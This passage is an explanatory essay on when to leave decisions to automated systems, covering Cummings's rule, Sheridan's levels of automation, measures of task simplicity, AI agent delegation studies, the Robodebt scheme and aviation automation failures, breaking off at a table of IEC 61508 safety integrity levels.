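# When to leave a decision to an automated system: task simplicity, failure rates and unanticipated events

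## The rule and the vocabulary it uses

Human-factors engineering is the study of how people and machines work together and how to design machines accordingly. One of its oldest questions is which parts of a job should go to people and which to machines. Engineers call this function allocation, and they face it whenever a machine could take over a person's task, such as landing an aircraft, shutting down a pump, approving a benefit claim or, more recently, changing a company's software. They can usually choose how much to automate. A machine can offer a suggestion, wait for approval before it acts, act unless somebody objects, or act without consulting anyone.

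Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot then teaching engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed one rule for making the choice in her 2004 paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. Cummings recommended higher levels of automation for rigid tasks with a low probability of system failure. A rigid task requires no flexibility in deciding, because a designer can fix the right response to every relevant condition in advance. She advised lower levels where many outside conditions keep changing and time is short, because of the risks involved and because no automated decision aid is perfectly reliable.

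Two years later, Cummings (2006) stated the first half of the rule more strongly in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. She wrote that for rigid tasks and dependable systems, "full automation often provides the best solution". This claim is stronger because some of the higher levels of automation still let a person stop the machine, whereas full automation, as she describes it, leaves the operator out of the decision. She cites in support Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which used a dynamic control task.

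Both versions of the rule call for high automation when the task is rigid and the machine is reliable, and for less when the environment changes and the machine is imperfect. Neither version covers a rigid task with a machine that often breaks down, or a changing environment with a very reliable machine. Cummings had no need to discuss the second case because she assumed that no decision aid could be reliable enough in a changing environment, but it is the most interesting case for the AI systems of 2026.

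### Who does what

The rule descends from a much older list. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, in which he and his co-authors listed eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints them. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the time at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising and using flexible procedures, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive and routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation), and doing many different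 things at once. Cummings's rule draws on two of these statements when it assigns routine work to the machine and improvisation to the person.

The Fitts group compared people with "present-day" machines and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Computers took over long-term storage decades ago, and machine learning has since given them a good deal of pattern recognition and inductive reasoning. Fitts came to regret the exercise and in 1962 called it "trivial and somewhat misleading". Inagaki cites other critics who found the list too general and complained that it had no numbers. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer whose work appears throughout this subject, pointed out that designers would need data about their particular setting to use the list, and that such data mostly do not exist. He accepted the facts in the list but saw people and machines as complementing each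 other rather than competing.

William Rouse, another engineer, sorted the traditional methods of dividing a job between people and machines into three strategies, which Inagaki summarises. Comparison allocation gives each function to whichever of the two does it better. Leftover allocation automates everything that technology can automate and leaves people the rest. Economic allocation gives a person any function that would cost more to automate than to staff. Inagaki objects that the leftover and economic strategies ignore the operators, who may end up unsure which functions they are responsible for. Comparison allocation treats operators better, but it still fixes the division permanently, and an operator who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may not do so after many hours.

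Cummings's rule is a comparison allocation with conditions. It also requires a way to specify *how much* to automate, which the Fitts list lacks.

### Ten levels of automation

By the 1970s computers could run a control loop by themselves for a while, and the operator's work began to shift from steering to supervising. In supervisory control, a person sets the goals, watches and occasionally steps in, while a computer makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how people and computers could share control of remote undersea vehicles. Distance alone is a reason to share some of that control. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres a second, so an acoustic command to a vehicle 1,500 metres down takes about a second to arrive, and the operator waits another second to learn what happened.

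Sheridan and Verplank's report introduced a ten-step scale that engineers still use. The table below follows Inagaki's simplified version and applies each step to one example, in which a detector beside a compressor in a gas plant picks up leaking gas, and a person or an automated system has to decide whether to shut the compressor down.

| Level | What the computer does | The gas leak |
|---|---|---|
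| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything | The operator reads a gauge, decides and pulls the switch |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A screen lists every possible response, from opening the vents to stopping the whole plant |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists two responses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends stopping the compressor |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The compressor stops once the operator presses "confirm" |
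| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The compressor stops after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The compressor stops and a message reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The compressor stops; the operator finds out why by querying the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The operator hears about some shutdowns and never about others |
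| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The compressor stops and restarts without any report or chance to intervene |

The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is out of the room, the compressor keeps running at level 5 but stops at level 6, because from level 6 up the machine needs nobody's approval. "Highly automated decision-making" here means level 6 and above, and "full automation" in Cummings's sense is at the top of that range.

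A person can be present, trained and formally in charge and still be working at level 6. Cummings mentions the operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The scale also applies to software. An AI coding agent works at level 5 if it asks before running each command, but at level 7 or higher if the approval step is switched off, depending on what it reports afterwards.

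### Four stages

The scale is limited because it mostly describes the moment of decision. A good deal happens before anyone decides to stop a compressor, and the decision then has to be carried out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different level.

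In the first stage, the gas plant's detector samples the air and raises the alarm. In the second, a program compares the reading with those of other detectors and estimates how soon the gas will reach an explosive concentration. The third stage is the choice between venting, closing a valve and shutting down, and in the fourth a relay cuts the power. One plant might automate the first two stages completely, have the computer recommend a response, and leave the operator to cut the power. Another might let the operator decide and then have a machine carry out a long shutdown sequence that people tend to get wrong.

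When only the information stages are automated, a person still makes the decision, but the designer has considerable influence. Inagaki describes an engine fire during a commercial aircraft's take-off. The sensors may detect the fire immediately, but the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a certain time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since it reached the take-off decision speed. The designer has therefore chosen when the pilots hear about the fire and can decide what to do.

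Collision warnings are an example of the third stage automated at a moderate level. When an airliner's traffic alert and collision avoidance system predicts a mid-air collision, it issues the instruction "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots are supposed to begin climbing within five seconds. They may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong, so Inagaki puts the system at level 4.

Researchers also combine level and stage into one measure, the degree of automation, which increases with a higher level or a later stage. Lecture slides from NASA illustrate it with the same kind of equipment. A display of all nearby aircraft gives a low level of help with understanding the situation, and a display of only the most likely threat gives a higher level of the same help. A spoken command to climb belongs to a later stage, decision and action.

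Splitting work into stages shows that a rigid task can be part of a situation that is not rigid, which the wording of Cummings's rule obscures. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, in Colombia, when a ground-proximity alarm sounded. The pilots immediately applied full thrust to climb away, but in the rush they did not retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier to slow the aircraft. The aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically would have prevented the accident, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together. Retracting the brakes required no judgement, although the emergency as a whole did. A designer who uses the rule therefore has to apply it to each function separately, not to a task as large as "flying an aircraft".

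### Related rules and where they differ

Cummings was not the first to say roughly this, and other versions differ from hers in important ways. In the procedure Parasuraman and colleagues propose, a designer picks a level of automation for each stage and first asks how it would affect the people involved, for instance whether it would impose new demands for coordination. The designer then considers secondary criteria, including the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. For air traffic control, they recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and a high level for decisions only where the risk is low. This distinction makes sense because a controller can still make a good choice after receiving a poor prediction, but has far fewer options once a machine has carried out a bad choice.

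The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included similar advice in its human-factors design standard in 2003, the year before Cummings's paper. The FAA advises giving users the tasks that require flexibility and adaptability in an unpredictable environment. It also advises that where uncertainty and risk are greater, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option (level 4). It allows high levels of automation for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk.

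*Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, by McDaniel, sets out sixteen rules that predate Cummings's by well over a decade. Its newest reference is a magazine article of 1 February 1988, so the rules date from that year or soon after. McDaniel worked at a US Air Force medical research laboratory and wrote for designers of combat aircraft. His rules require that the pilot be able to override any automated function and give informed consent before a weapon fires. When an automated function fails, the system must hold a safe state, one in which waiting does little harm, until the pilot takes over.

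McDaniel considers the higher levels of automation more appropriate for "highly reliable, low criticality functions". Cummings's conditions for high automation include reliability but not criticality, meaning how much survival or the mission depends on the function. This matters for the gas compressor, because an emergency shutdown can be rigid and reliable but is also critical. Cummings's rule favours automating the shutdown fully, whereas McDaniel would accept automation only with a manual backup or redundant equipment, and would leave the function to a person if neither could be made reliable. He conceded that nobody had yet gathered the data to determine which level of automation was permissible at each level of reliability.

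McDaniel drew up his own scale, and its numbers do not match those in the table above. At his level 6, the system waits indefinitely for the pilot to press "go", which is level 5 in the table. His level 7 is the one with the veto period.

The judgement that a function is too unreliable to automate can also become outdated. McDaniel reported that pilots rejected automatic control of the flight path because the technology could not fly as well or as reliably as they could. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (January 2026) described crewed fighters in which an intelligent autopilot would do the manoeuvring, leaving the pilot free to manage other combat tasks.

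### Four premises

Cummings states her rule in two sentences, but it depends on four separate claims about machines and people:

1. Rigid tasks suit machines, provided that the machines seldom fail.
2. Changing settings produce events that the machine was not built for.
3. People handle such events better than machines do.
4. A person kept in the decision will be able to use that advantage when the time comes.

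The first premise supports the advice to automate. Cummings explains that automation works when a correct and comprehensive algorithm can take account of all the known constraints and reach a decision quickly. The second premise concerns algorithms that leave out a relevant factor. Cummings calls them brittle because they may produce wrong or misleading suggestions. The third premise comes from the Fitts list, and the FAA repeats it when it advises against decision aids for tasks in which people excel, such as adapting to novel situations. For the fourth, Cummings relies on researchers who hold that lower levels of automation keep operators mentally engaged but increase their workload.

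Suppose the gas plant runs its shutdown at level 6, with 20 seconds for a veto, and one night solvent fumes from a painting crew reach the detector. Gas leaks were among the design conditions, the range of situations for which the designers built and tested the system. The designers never thought of paint fumes, so the fumes are an unanticipated event, one for which they prepared no response. If the compressor stops, that is an automation failure in the sense used here, because the system did not deliver what the situation required, even though every component worked. An operator who smells the paint, works out what happened and cancels the shutdown in time shows adaptability, the ability to find an acceptable response to an unanticipated event in the time available.

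The advice to keep automation low in such a place depends on all of the second, third and fourth premises. Fumes of this kind must occur often enough to matter, and the operator must be better than the machine at recognising them. Within the 20 seconds, the operator must also be watching the screen, still know how the plant works, and be willing to doubt an alarm that has always been right before.

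## What makes a decision simple enough to automate

Cummings's rule recommends high automation for rigid tasks, and it is tempting to read "rigid" as "simple". But people call a decision simple for at least five different reasons, and a decision can have one of these properties while lacking another:

1. Somebody can list the relevant conditions in advance. Choosing a route for a delivery van fails this test, because a burst water main can close a road that the planner assumed was open.
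2. There are few possible outcomes. Naming the animal in a photograph is harder if it could belong to any of 500 species.
3. A correct answer exists and somebody can check it. An expert who examines an old painting has only two verdicts to choose from, genuine or fake, but may never find out whether the verdict was right.
4. Conditions stay the same. A spam filter also has two outcomes, but spammers keep rewriting their messages to get past it.
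5. The decision requires no value judgement. If one donated kidney suits two patients equally well, no further test will tell the hospital whether to prefer the younger patient or the one who has waited longer.

A task can be rigid without being simple in all of these ways. Looking up a price in a postal tariff, for example, is completely rigid even though the tariff may contain thousands of prices.

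Decisions that are short, routine, easy for people or low in stakes may still have none of the five properties. A football referee has a second or two to decide whether a tackle was reckless, and that decision is a value judgement. A family doctor may see thirty sore throats a week, one of which is the first sign of a rare illness. Almost any adult can follow a traffic officer's hand signals, but Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, called this extremely difficult for a driverless car. A bad film recommendation does little harm, but there is no correct recommendation to compare it with.

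### Skill, rule and knowledge

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted the behaviour of people who operate machines into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is a practised, nearly automatic movement that corrects an error, as when a pilot sees the altimeter drift from 3,000 feet and eases the controls. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, as when an engine light comes on and the pilot works through the matching checklist. When no procedure fits, people need knowledge-based behaviour, in which they form a plan from a mental model of the system. Cummings gives the example of the US Airways captain who had to choose between landing at a nearby airport and landing in the Hudson River after his engines failed over New York in 2009.

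Cummings put a fourth level, expertise, above Rasmussen's three. People reach it only by using their knowledge in very different conditions, so a pilot who has handled many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same hours without any. She also added an axis for uncertainty, which rises from skills to expertise and can come from the environment, the sensors, the operator or the algorithm. Her advice follows the four levels:

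| Level | Example from flying | What to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding height, heading and speed | The whole task, if reliable sensors report the aircraft's state and any error |
| Rule | Working through an engine checklist | Possibly the whole task, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Choosing where to land without engines | The organising, filtering and combining of data |
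| Expertise | Sizing up a failure unlike any before it | Support for a person who does the reasoning |

Two tasks on the same level can call for different treatment because they differ on the uncertainty axis. Keeping an airliner in level flight and keeping a car in its lane are both skills. By 2014, an airliner's gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite navigation could measure its state more precisely than any pilot, whereas a driverless car depended on sensors that became unreliable in rain or on wet roads.

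Cummings's estimate of what computers could do is now more dated than the framework. In 2014 she considered knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now" and cited as a recent breakthrough an image-recognition program that was right 15.8% of the time. AI systems now write software and mathematical proofs for which no stored procedure exists, and robotaxis carry passengers. A designer can no longer tell from a task's level whether a machine can do it. Uncertainty still matters, because even an excellent reasoner will make mistakes if its sensor data is wrong.

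### Conditions for a decision algorithm

Rasmussen's levels describe how a person does a task, but a designer also needs to know what is available for building an automated version. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written by two psychologists with opposite views of expert intuition, gives five conditions for building and using a decision algorithm. The designers must be confident that their list of variables is adequate. They need a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases. The benefits must justify the cost, and changing conditions must be unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete.

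Suppose a bank wants a formula for approving small loans. Income, debts and payment history are plausible variables, repayment within five years is a measurable criterion, and the bank's files contain thousands of similar cases. A recession could make the formula obsolete. The bank also makes a value judgement when it picks its criterion, because it treats a repaid loan as a good loan whether or not the money helped the borrower. Kahneman and Klein do not list the absence of value judgements as a condition for using a formula. Once the bank has chosen the criterion, the formula can run without further judgement, and people can easily forget that the choice involved one.

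Kahneman and Klein also describe two settings in which algorithms do better than people. The first is a highly predictable environment, such as an airport's automatic train line, where people would be nearly perfect if their attention never lapsed. The second is an environment with only weak clues to the right answer, where people struggle to spot the patterns and apply them inconsistently. A formula for predicting which students will drop out of university may often be wrong and still beat the admissions staff. Cummings's rule covers only the first setting.

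### Measuring complexity

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, put a number on one of the five properties, the number of possible outcomes. They measure a task's complexity by its entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain somebody is before starting:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. If there are n equally likely outcomes, H is ln n. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Naming an animal among 500 equally likely species has an entropy of ln 500, or about 6.21, nine times as much.

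Their other example is a truck driver's vehicle inspection, which consists of about 20 yes-or-no checks, such as whether there is enough oil. If each check were an independent coin toss, the total entropy would be 20 × 0.69, or about 13.9, more than twice the figure for the 500 species. But most parts of most trucks work. If each item is in order 95% of the time, the entropy of each check falls to about 0.20 and the total to about 4.0, well below the species task. A task's complexity therefore depends on how predictable the answers are as well as how many are possible.

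Li and colleagues then use entropy to estimate how much labour a machine can save. They assume that a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty that the person has to remove. Psychologists have evidence for this in the Hick–Hyman law, according to which reaction time rises in a straight line with the entropy of a choice. The share of labour saved is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

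where H_AI is the uncertainty that remains after the machine has done its part, and H_req is what remains after a worker has done the job to the usual standard. Suppose the usual standard for the species task leaves 0.21, and a program that narrows 500 species to a shortlist leaves 2.21. The program has removed 4 of the 6 units that the job requires, so r is two-thirds and a biologist does the rest. Full automation corresponds to r = 1.

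To see how r changes in practice, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations and fitted a curve to the results. With a small model and little data, they estimate that the machine saves 80.4% of the labour on a two-outcome task and 35.1% on a 500-outcome task. With four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size, the estimates rise to 91.1% and 75.1%, closing most of the gap between the two tasks.

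Cost matters at least as much as complexity. If every firm had to build its own system, full automation would be the cheapest choice for only 2.4% of the labour costs that computer vision could replace. Partial automation would save another 8.4%, and the remaining 89.2% would not be worth automating. If the whole US economy shared one system for each task, full automation would be cheapest for 95.8%, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper bound. They conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but this estimate suggests otherwise for any task that many firms have in common. The tasks are equally complex in both calculations, which differ only in how many users share the development cost.

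Entropy is a poor measure of the other four properties. It does not account for outcomes missing from the list, such as a 501st species, and a choice between two patients can have the same entropy as a choice between two kinds of screw. The estimates also cover only visual tasks and rely on workers' own reports of how often they make mistakes.

### Which tasks AI agents can take over whole

Researchers have tried other measures for AI agents, which are language models that carry out work in several steps with tools such as a web browser. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) defines complexity as the number and organisation of the skills and steps that a task requires. In practice the researchers count the steps, because they could not reliably estimate how the steps depend on each other or how much the environment changes. They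 define an agent's autonomy as the highest number of steps at which it still succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%. Success rates fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering, one of the agents' best fields. For a task above the limit, the researchers advise breaking it up and giving the agent the smaller parts.

Wang and colleagues also examined 43 agent benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and found that most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management is 88% digital by their estimate but accounts for only 1.4% of the examples. They attribute the imbalance to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and whose results are easy to verify. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent makes decisions that nobody can check.

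*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) covers far more kinds of work, though less directly. Two of Anthropic's language models rated 18,796 descriptions of job tasks by how much of each task an agent could do. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, the ratings imply that 35.2% of working time was at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% was fully delegable, meaning that a person would only assign the task and accept the result.

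Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that much shorter tasks, such as a nurse checking a patient's grip, are often part of a physical or personal activity, so an agent cannot complete them separately. This is one reason not to assume that a short task is simple. Longer tasks usually combine several steps, and a single step that needs a person rules out full delegation.

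The models also recorded obstacles to delegation: a need for physical presence, a law or licence that requires a person to sign, a need for personal trust, or a lack of access to systems and data. For managers, 82% of the work could be delegated in part, but hardly any in full. Clerical work had the largest fully delegable share, and the models flagged accountability as an obstacle for only 11% of it, compared with 45% of professionals' work. Many of the reasons for keeping people involved have little to do with how difficult the task is.

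These figures, including the 12 minutes, are estimates by AI models. One of the two models rated 51.4% of working time as at least partly delegable, and the other rated 35.3%. People who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers chose the same level as the models' consensus 71% of the time.

### Decisions without discretion

Lawyers developed their own version of the rule for rigid tasks in the same year as Cummings. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government on administrative law, published *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*. The council advised that a computer system should generally make a decision itself, rather than help an official make it, only if the decision involves no discretion. An official has discretion when the law allows a choice between several lawful outcomes. Whether an applicant has turned 67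 is a question of fact, but whether the applicant is "a fit and proper person" to hold a licence calls for judgement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for government agencies, *Automated Decision-making*, builds on the council's 27 principles.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies on drafting Australian legislation, still distinguishes objective criteria from judgements, such as whether somebody has made reasonable efforts or whether an action is in the public interest. An agency needs express authority from parliament before a computer can make decisions under an Act, and a named office-holder must take ultimate responsibility for them. Senate committees check whether a system would "fetter" a discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration. A machine that follows its instructions perfectly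 can still break the law this way, because parliament intended a person to consider each case.

According to *Artificial intelligence and administrative discretion*, some legal systems prohibit automated discretionary decisions completely, while others permit them in specific cases. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a law provides for it and the decision involves no discretion or room for evaluation.

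The discretion test covers two of the five properties well. It excludes value judgements, and it tends to exclude decisions whose relevant conditions nobody can list, since discretion is often granted because they can't be listed. It does not cover whether the facts entered into the computer are true.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly been overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the government's tax records gave earnings over a longer period, usually a year. The computer divided the annual figure by 26 and compared this average with the income the person had reported. People received a debt notice if they could not disprove the average, which sometimes required payslips from years before.

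Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits for the other 16. The computer spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, it calculates that she received A$425 too much in each of the 16 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$6,800 even though she owes nothing.

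The calculation seems to have all five properties. The rules listed the relevant conditions and stayed much the same, the result was a single sum, payslips could confirm it, and it required no value judgement. The mistake was to assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight. This is least likely to be true of casual workers and people between jobs, who are also likely to need benefits. A correct answer existed, but the government left recipients to check the result.

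An official who made this assumption about one file would have harmed one person, but the computer applied it to every file. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel now lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation. When Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A more recent count is that at least 450,000 people were wrongly assessed (Kate Chaney, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026). A royal commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023 (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026). It made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated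 decision-making review body*).

Australia had not adopted such a framework when it began to relax the discretion test. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making* reports that the bill permitted automated decisions even where they involved "a discretion being exercised" or an evaluative judgement. The Human Technology Institute (2026), at the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate inquiry that the provisions would cover many types of decision. The government described a narrower purpose. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) mentions administrative tasks such as processing claims, and an amendment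 requiring the scheme's chief executive to publish certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Parliament passed the bill in August, according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026).

Three weeks later Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements. It would also require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). These duties are more relevant to Robodebt's failure than the limit on automating discretion, because Robodebt's arithmetic involved no discretion. Anyone seriously assessing its risks would have had to check where the fortnightly figures came from.

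### Hard to do, easy to check

Some extremely hard decisions are still good candidates for automation. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The statement concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger matrices follow the same pattern with more products.

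The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute than the permanent. For a 20-by-20 table, a standard shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. No comparable shortcut is known for the permanent, and the direct method adds up about 2.4 billion billion products. The proofs establish that no such shortcut exists, because the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

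Finding such a proof is among the least rigid tasks, because nobody could list the useful ideas in advance and the number of possible arguments is unlimited. But Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the steps before it. This means nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof or understand how it found it.

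A good checker also makes an unreliable machine useful. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%, and a perfect checker will pick it out. Without a checker, the user would have about 99 wrong proofs for every correct one and no way to tell them apart.

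The checker has to be very good, however. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct and the checker accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, it will pass about 99 wrong answers along with the 100 correct ones, so nearly half of what it passes is wrong. Few fields have a checker as strict as Lean. Software tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Even in mathematics, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so people have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

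Checking can make up for a lack of simplicity only if it happens before the decision takes effect and takes fewer resources than making the decision some other way. A mathematician who discards a failed proof loses only computing time, but a plant operator who finds an error after it has caused an explosion cannot undo the damage. Where both conditions hold, Cummings's requirement that the task be rigid is too strict.

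### Making the environment simpler

Engineers can also change the machine's surroundings instead of the machine. Driverless metros have carried passengers since the early 1980s, when lines opened in Kobe and Lille, decades before cars could drive themselves in cities. A metro train runs on rails, so the computer doesn't have to steer. It controls the speed, brakes and doors. Tunnels and fences keep out pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic, and the signalling system tracks where the other trains are. To convert Line 1 of the Paris Métro, which had opened in 1900, the operator installed doors along the platform edges to keep people from falling or climbing onto the track. The line has run without drivers since 2012.

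These changes create most of the five properties. They shorten the list of relevant conditions, keep those conditions stable and leave the computer few actions to choose from. Stopping is also usually safe. Fire is one exception, because a train that stops in a smoke-filled tunnel may trap its passengers, so designers have to prepare a different response and keep staff in a control room.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this approach enveloping, after the term for the space within which an industrial robot can move. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), he argues that AI succeeds largely where people have adapted the environment to it. His example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which spraying hot water is enough to clean plates, rather than a robot that scrubs them at the sink as a person would, and people learned to load the box properly.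 Floridi worries that people may end up arranging their lives to suit the limits of their machines.

Enveloping can have physical side effects too. Cummings describes driverless trucks that shuttle between fixed points in mines, day and night and in any weather. They followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts into the road, making it difficult for human drivers to use. Engineers had to program some variation into the trucks' paths.

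An office can make a decision simple enough to automate by improving the records it works from. In 2018 large Australian employers began reporting wages to the tax office electronically each time they paid their staff. Robodebt was already running by then and used annual totals. For someone who worked only ten fortnights of the year, pay-by-pay records would have shown wages in those ten and nothing in the other sixteen, and the same arithmetic would have produced no debt.

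## What counts as a failure and how rare it must be

Cummings's rule requires a low probability of system failure as well as a rigid task. She gave no figure, and a figure would mean little without a definition of failure. Suppose the maker of the gas detector expects it to break once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Painters visit the plant twice a year, and each time their fumes cause the detector to shut the compressor down. The plant manager counts these shutdowns as failures and so records more than 20 over the 11 years, while the maker counts only the one breakdown.

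The manager's count is the useful one for function allocation, because production stops whether or not the detector is broken. The painters' shutdowns therefore count as automation failures.

### Failures without a broken part

Studies of how people cope with failing automation have often used a narrower idea of failure. In a typical experiment, a function suddenly stops working and the participant has to take over. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, used aviation accidents and incidents to show how much this idea leaves out, and sorted automation failures into three classes.

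Elementary failures are faults in a single component or its programming. In 2005, ice formed on the airspeed sensors of Midwest Express Flight 490, and the crew lost reliable speed readings.

In a systemic failure, parts work badly together, or work as designed in conditions that nobody designed them for. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft came close to a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) lists the three conditions that activated it: a sensor reported a steep angle, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor was wrong, and MCAS, as programmed, repeatedly trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes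 killed 346 people. The paper points out that a person who knew the purpose of MCAS and saw the sensor's readings would have suspected the sensor, because a stalling aircraft does not climb and gain speed normally.

The remaining class consists of breakdowns between the automation and its operators. In July 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco expecting the automatic throttle to maintain their speed. The throttle was working, but their earlier inputs had put it into a mode that left the engines at idle. The aircraft slowed and struck a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

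Skraaning and Jamieson classify slips and misconceptions by people and organisations separately. In 1972, for example, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that somebody had accidentally switched off the function holding their altitude. The aircraft descended into the Florida Everglades, and about 100 people died.

The classification drew fifteen published replies. Van Paassen and colleagues proposed four classes of their own, one of which, design-induced failure, covers equipment that works as built but defeats the purpose of its operators or designers. Their small example is from January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. As its designers intended, a device automatically opened the flight-deck door when the cabin lost pressure, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Randall Mumaw, in *Not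 Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argued that human-factors specialists should concentrate on whether the displays show a crew what the automation is doing, including when it "performs as designed". The Asiana crash supports his argument, because a clear warning that nothing was controlling their speed might have helped those pilots more than a better classification, which would not have helped them at all.

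Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the concept of automation failure as people define the system more broadly. If the system includes poor training, a vague manual and a rushed manager, almost any accident is an automation failure. This is a serious problem for experimenters, who have to agree on what they are testing. It matters less to someone deciding whether to automate a function, who needs to know how often things will go wrong, whatever the failures are called.

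Component failure rates cannot show how often a whole system will fail. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 twice pitched down without warning off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. One of its units had sent data with the wrong label, so the flight computers misread the angle of the wings to the air. RealKM (2017) quotes the finding that this fault had occurred only three times in over 128 million hours of operation, or about once in 43 million hours. But van Paassen and colleagues explain that the fault could cause injuries only because the false values were brief enough to pass the software's checks. This weakness in the checks was present on every flight, and records of broken units would not have revealed it.

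### Numerical targets

Engineers nevertheless need targets. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as the gas plant's automatic shutdown. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often a system may fail dangerously:

| Level | Systems needed once a year or less: failures per demand | Systems in frequent or continuous use: failures per hour |
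|---|---|---|
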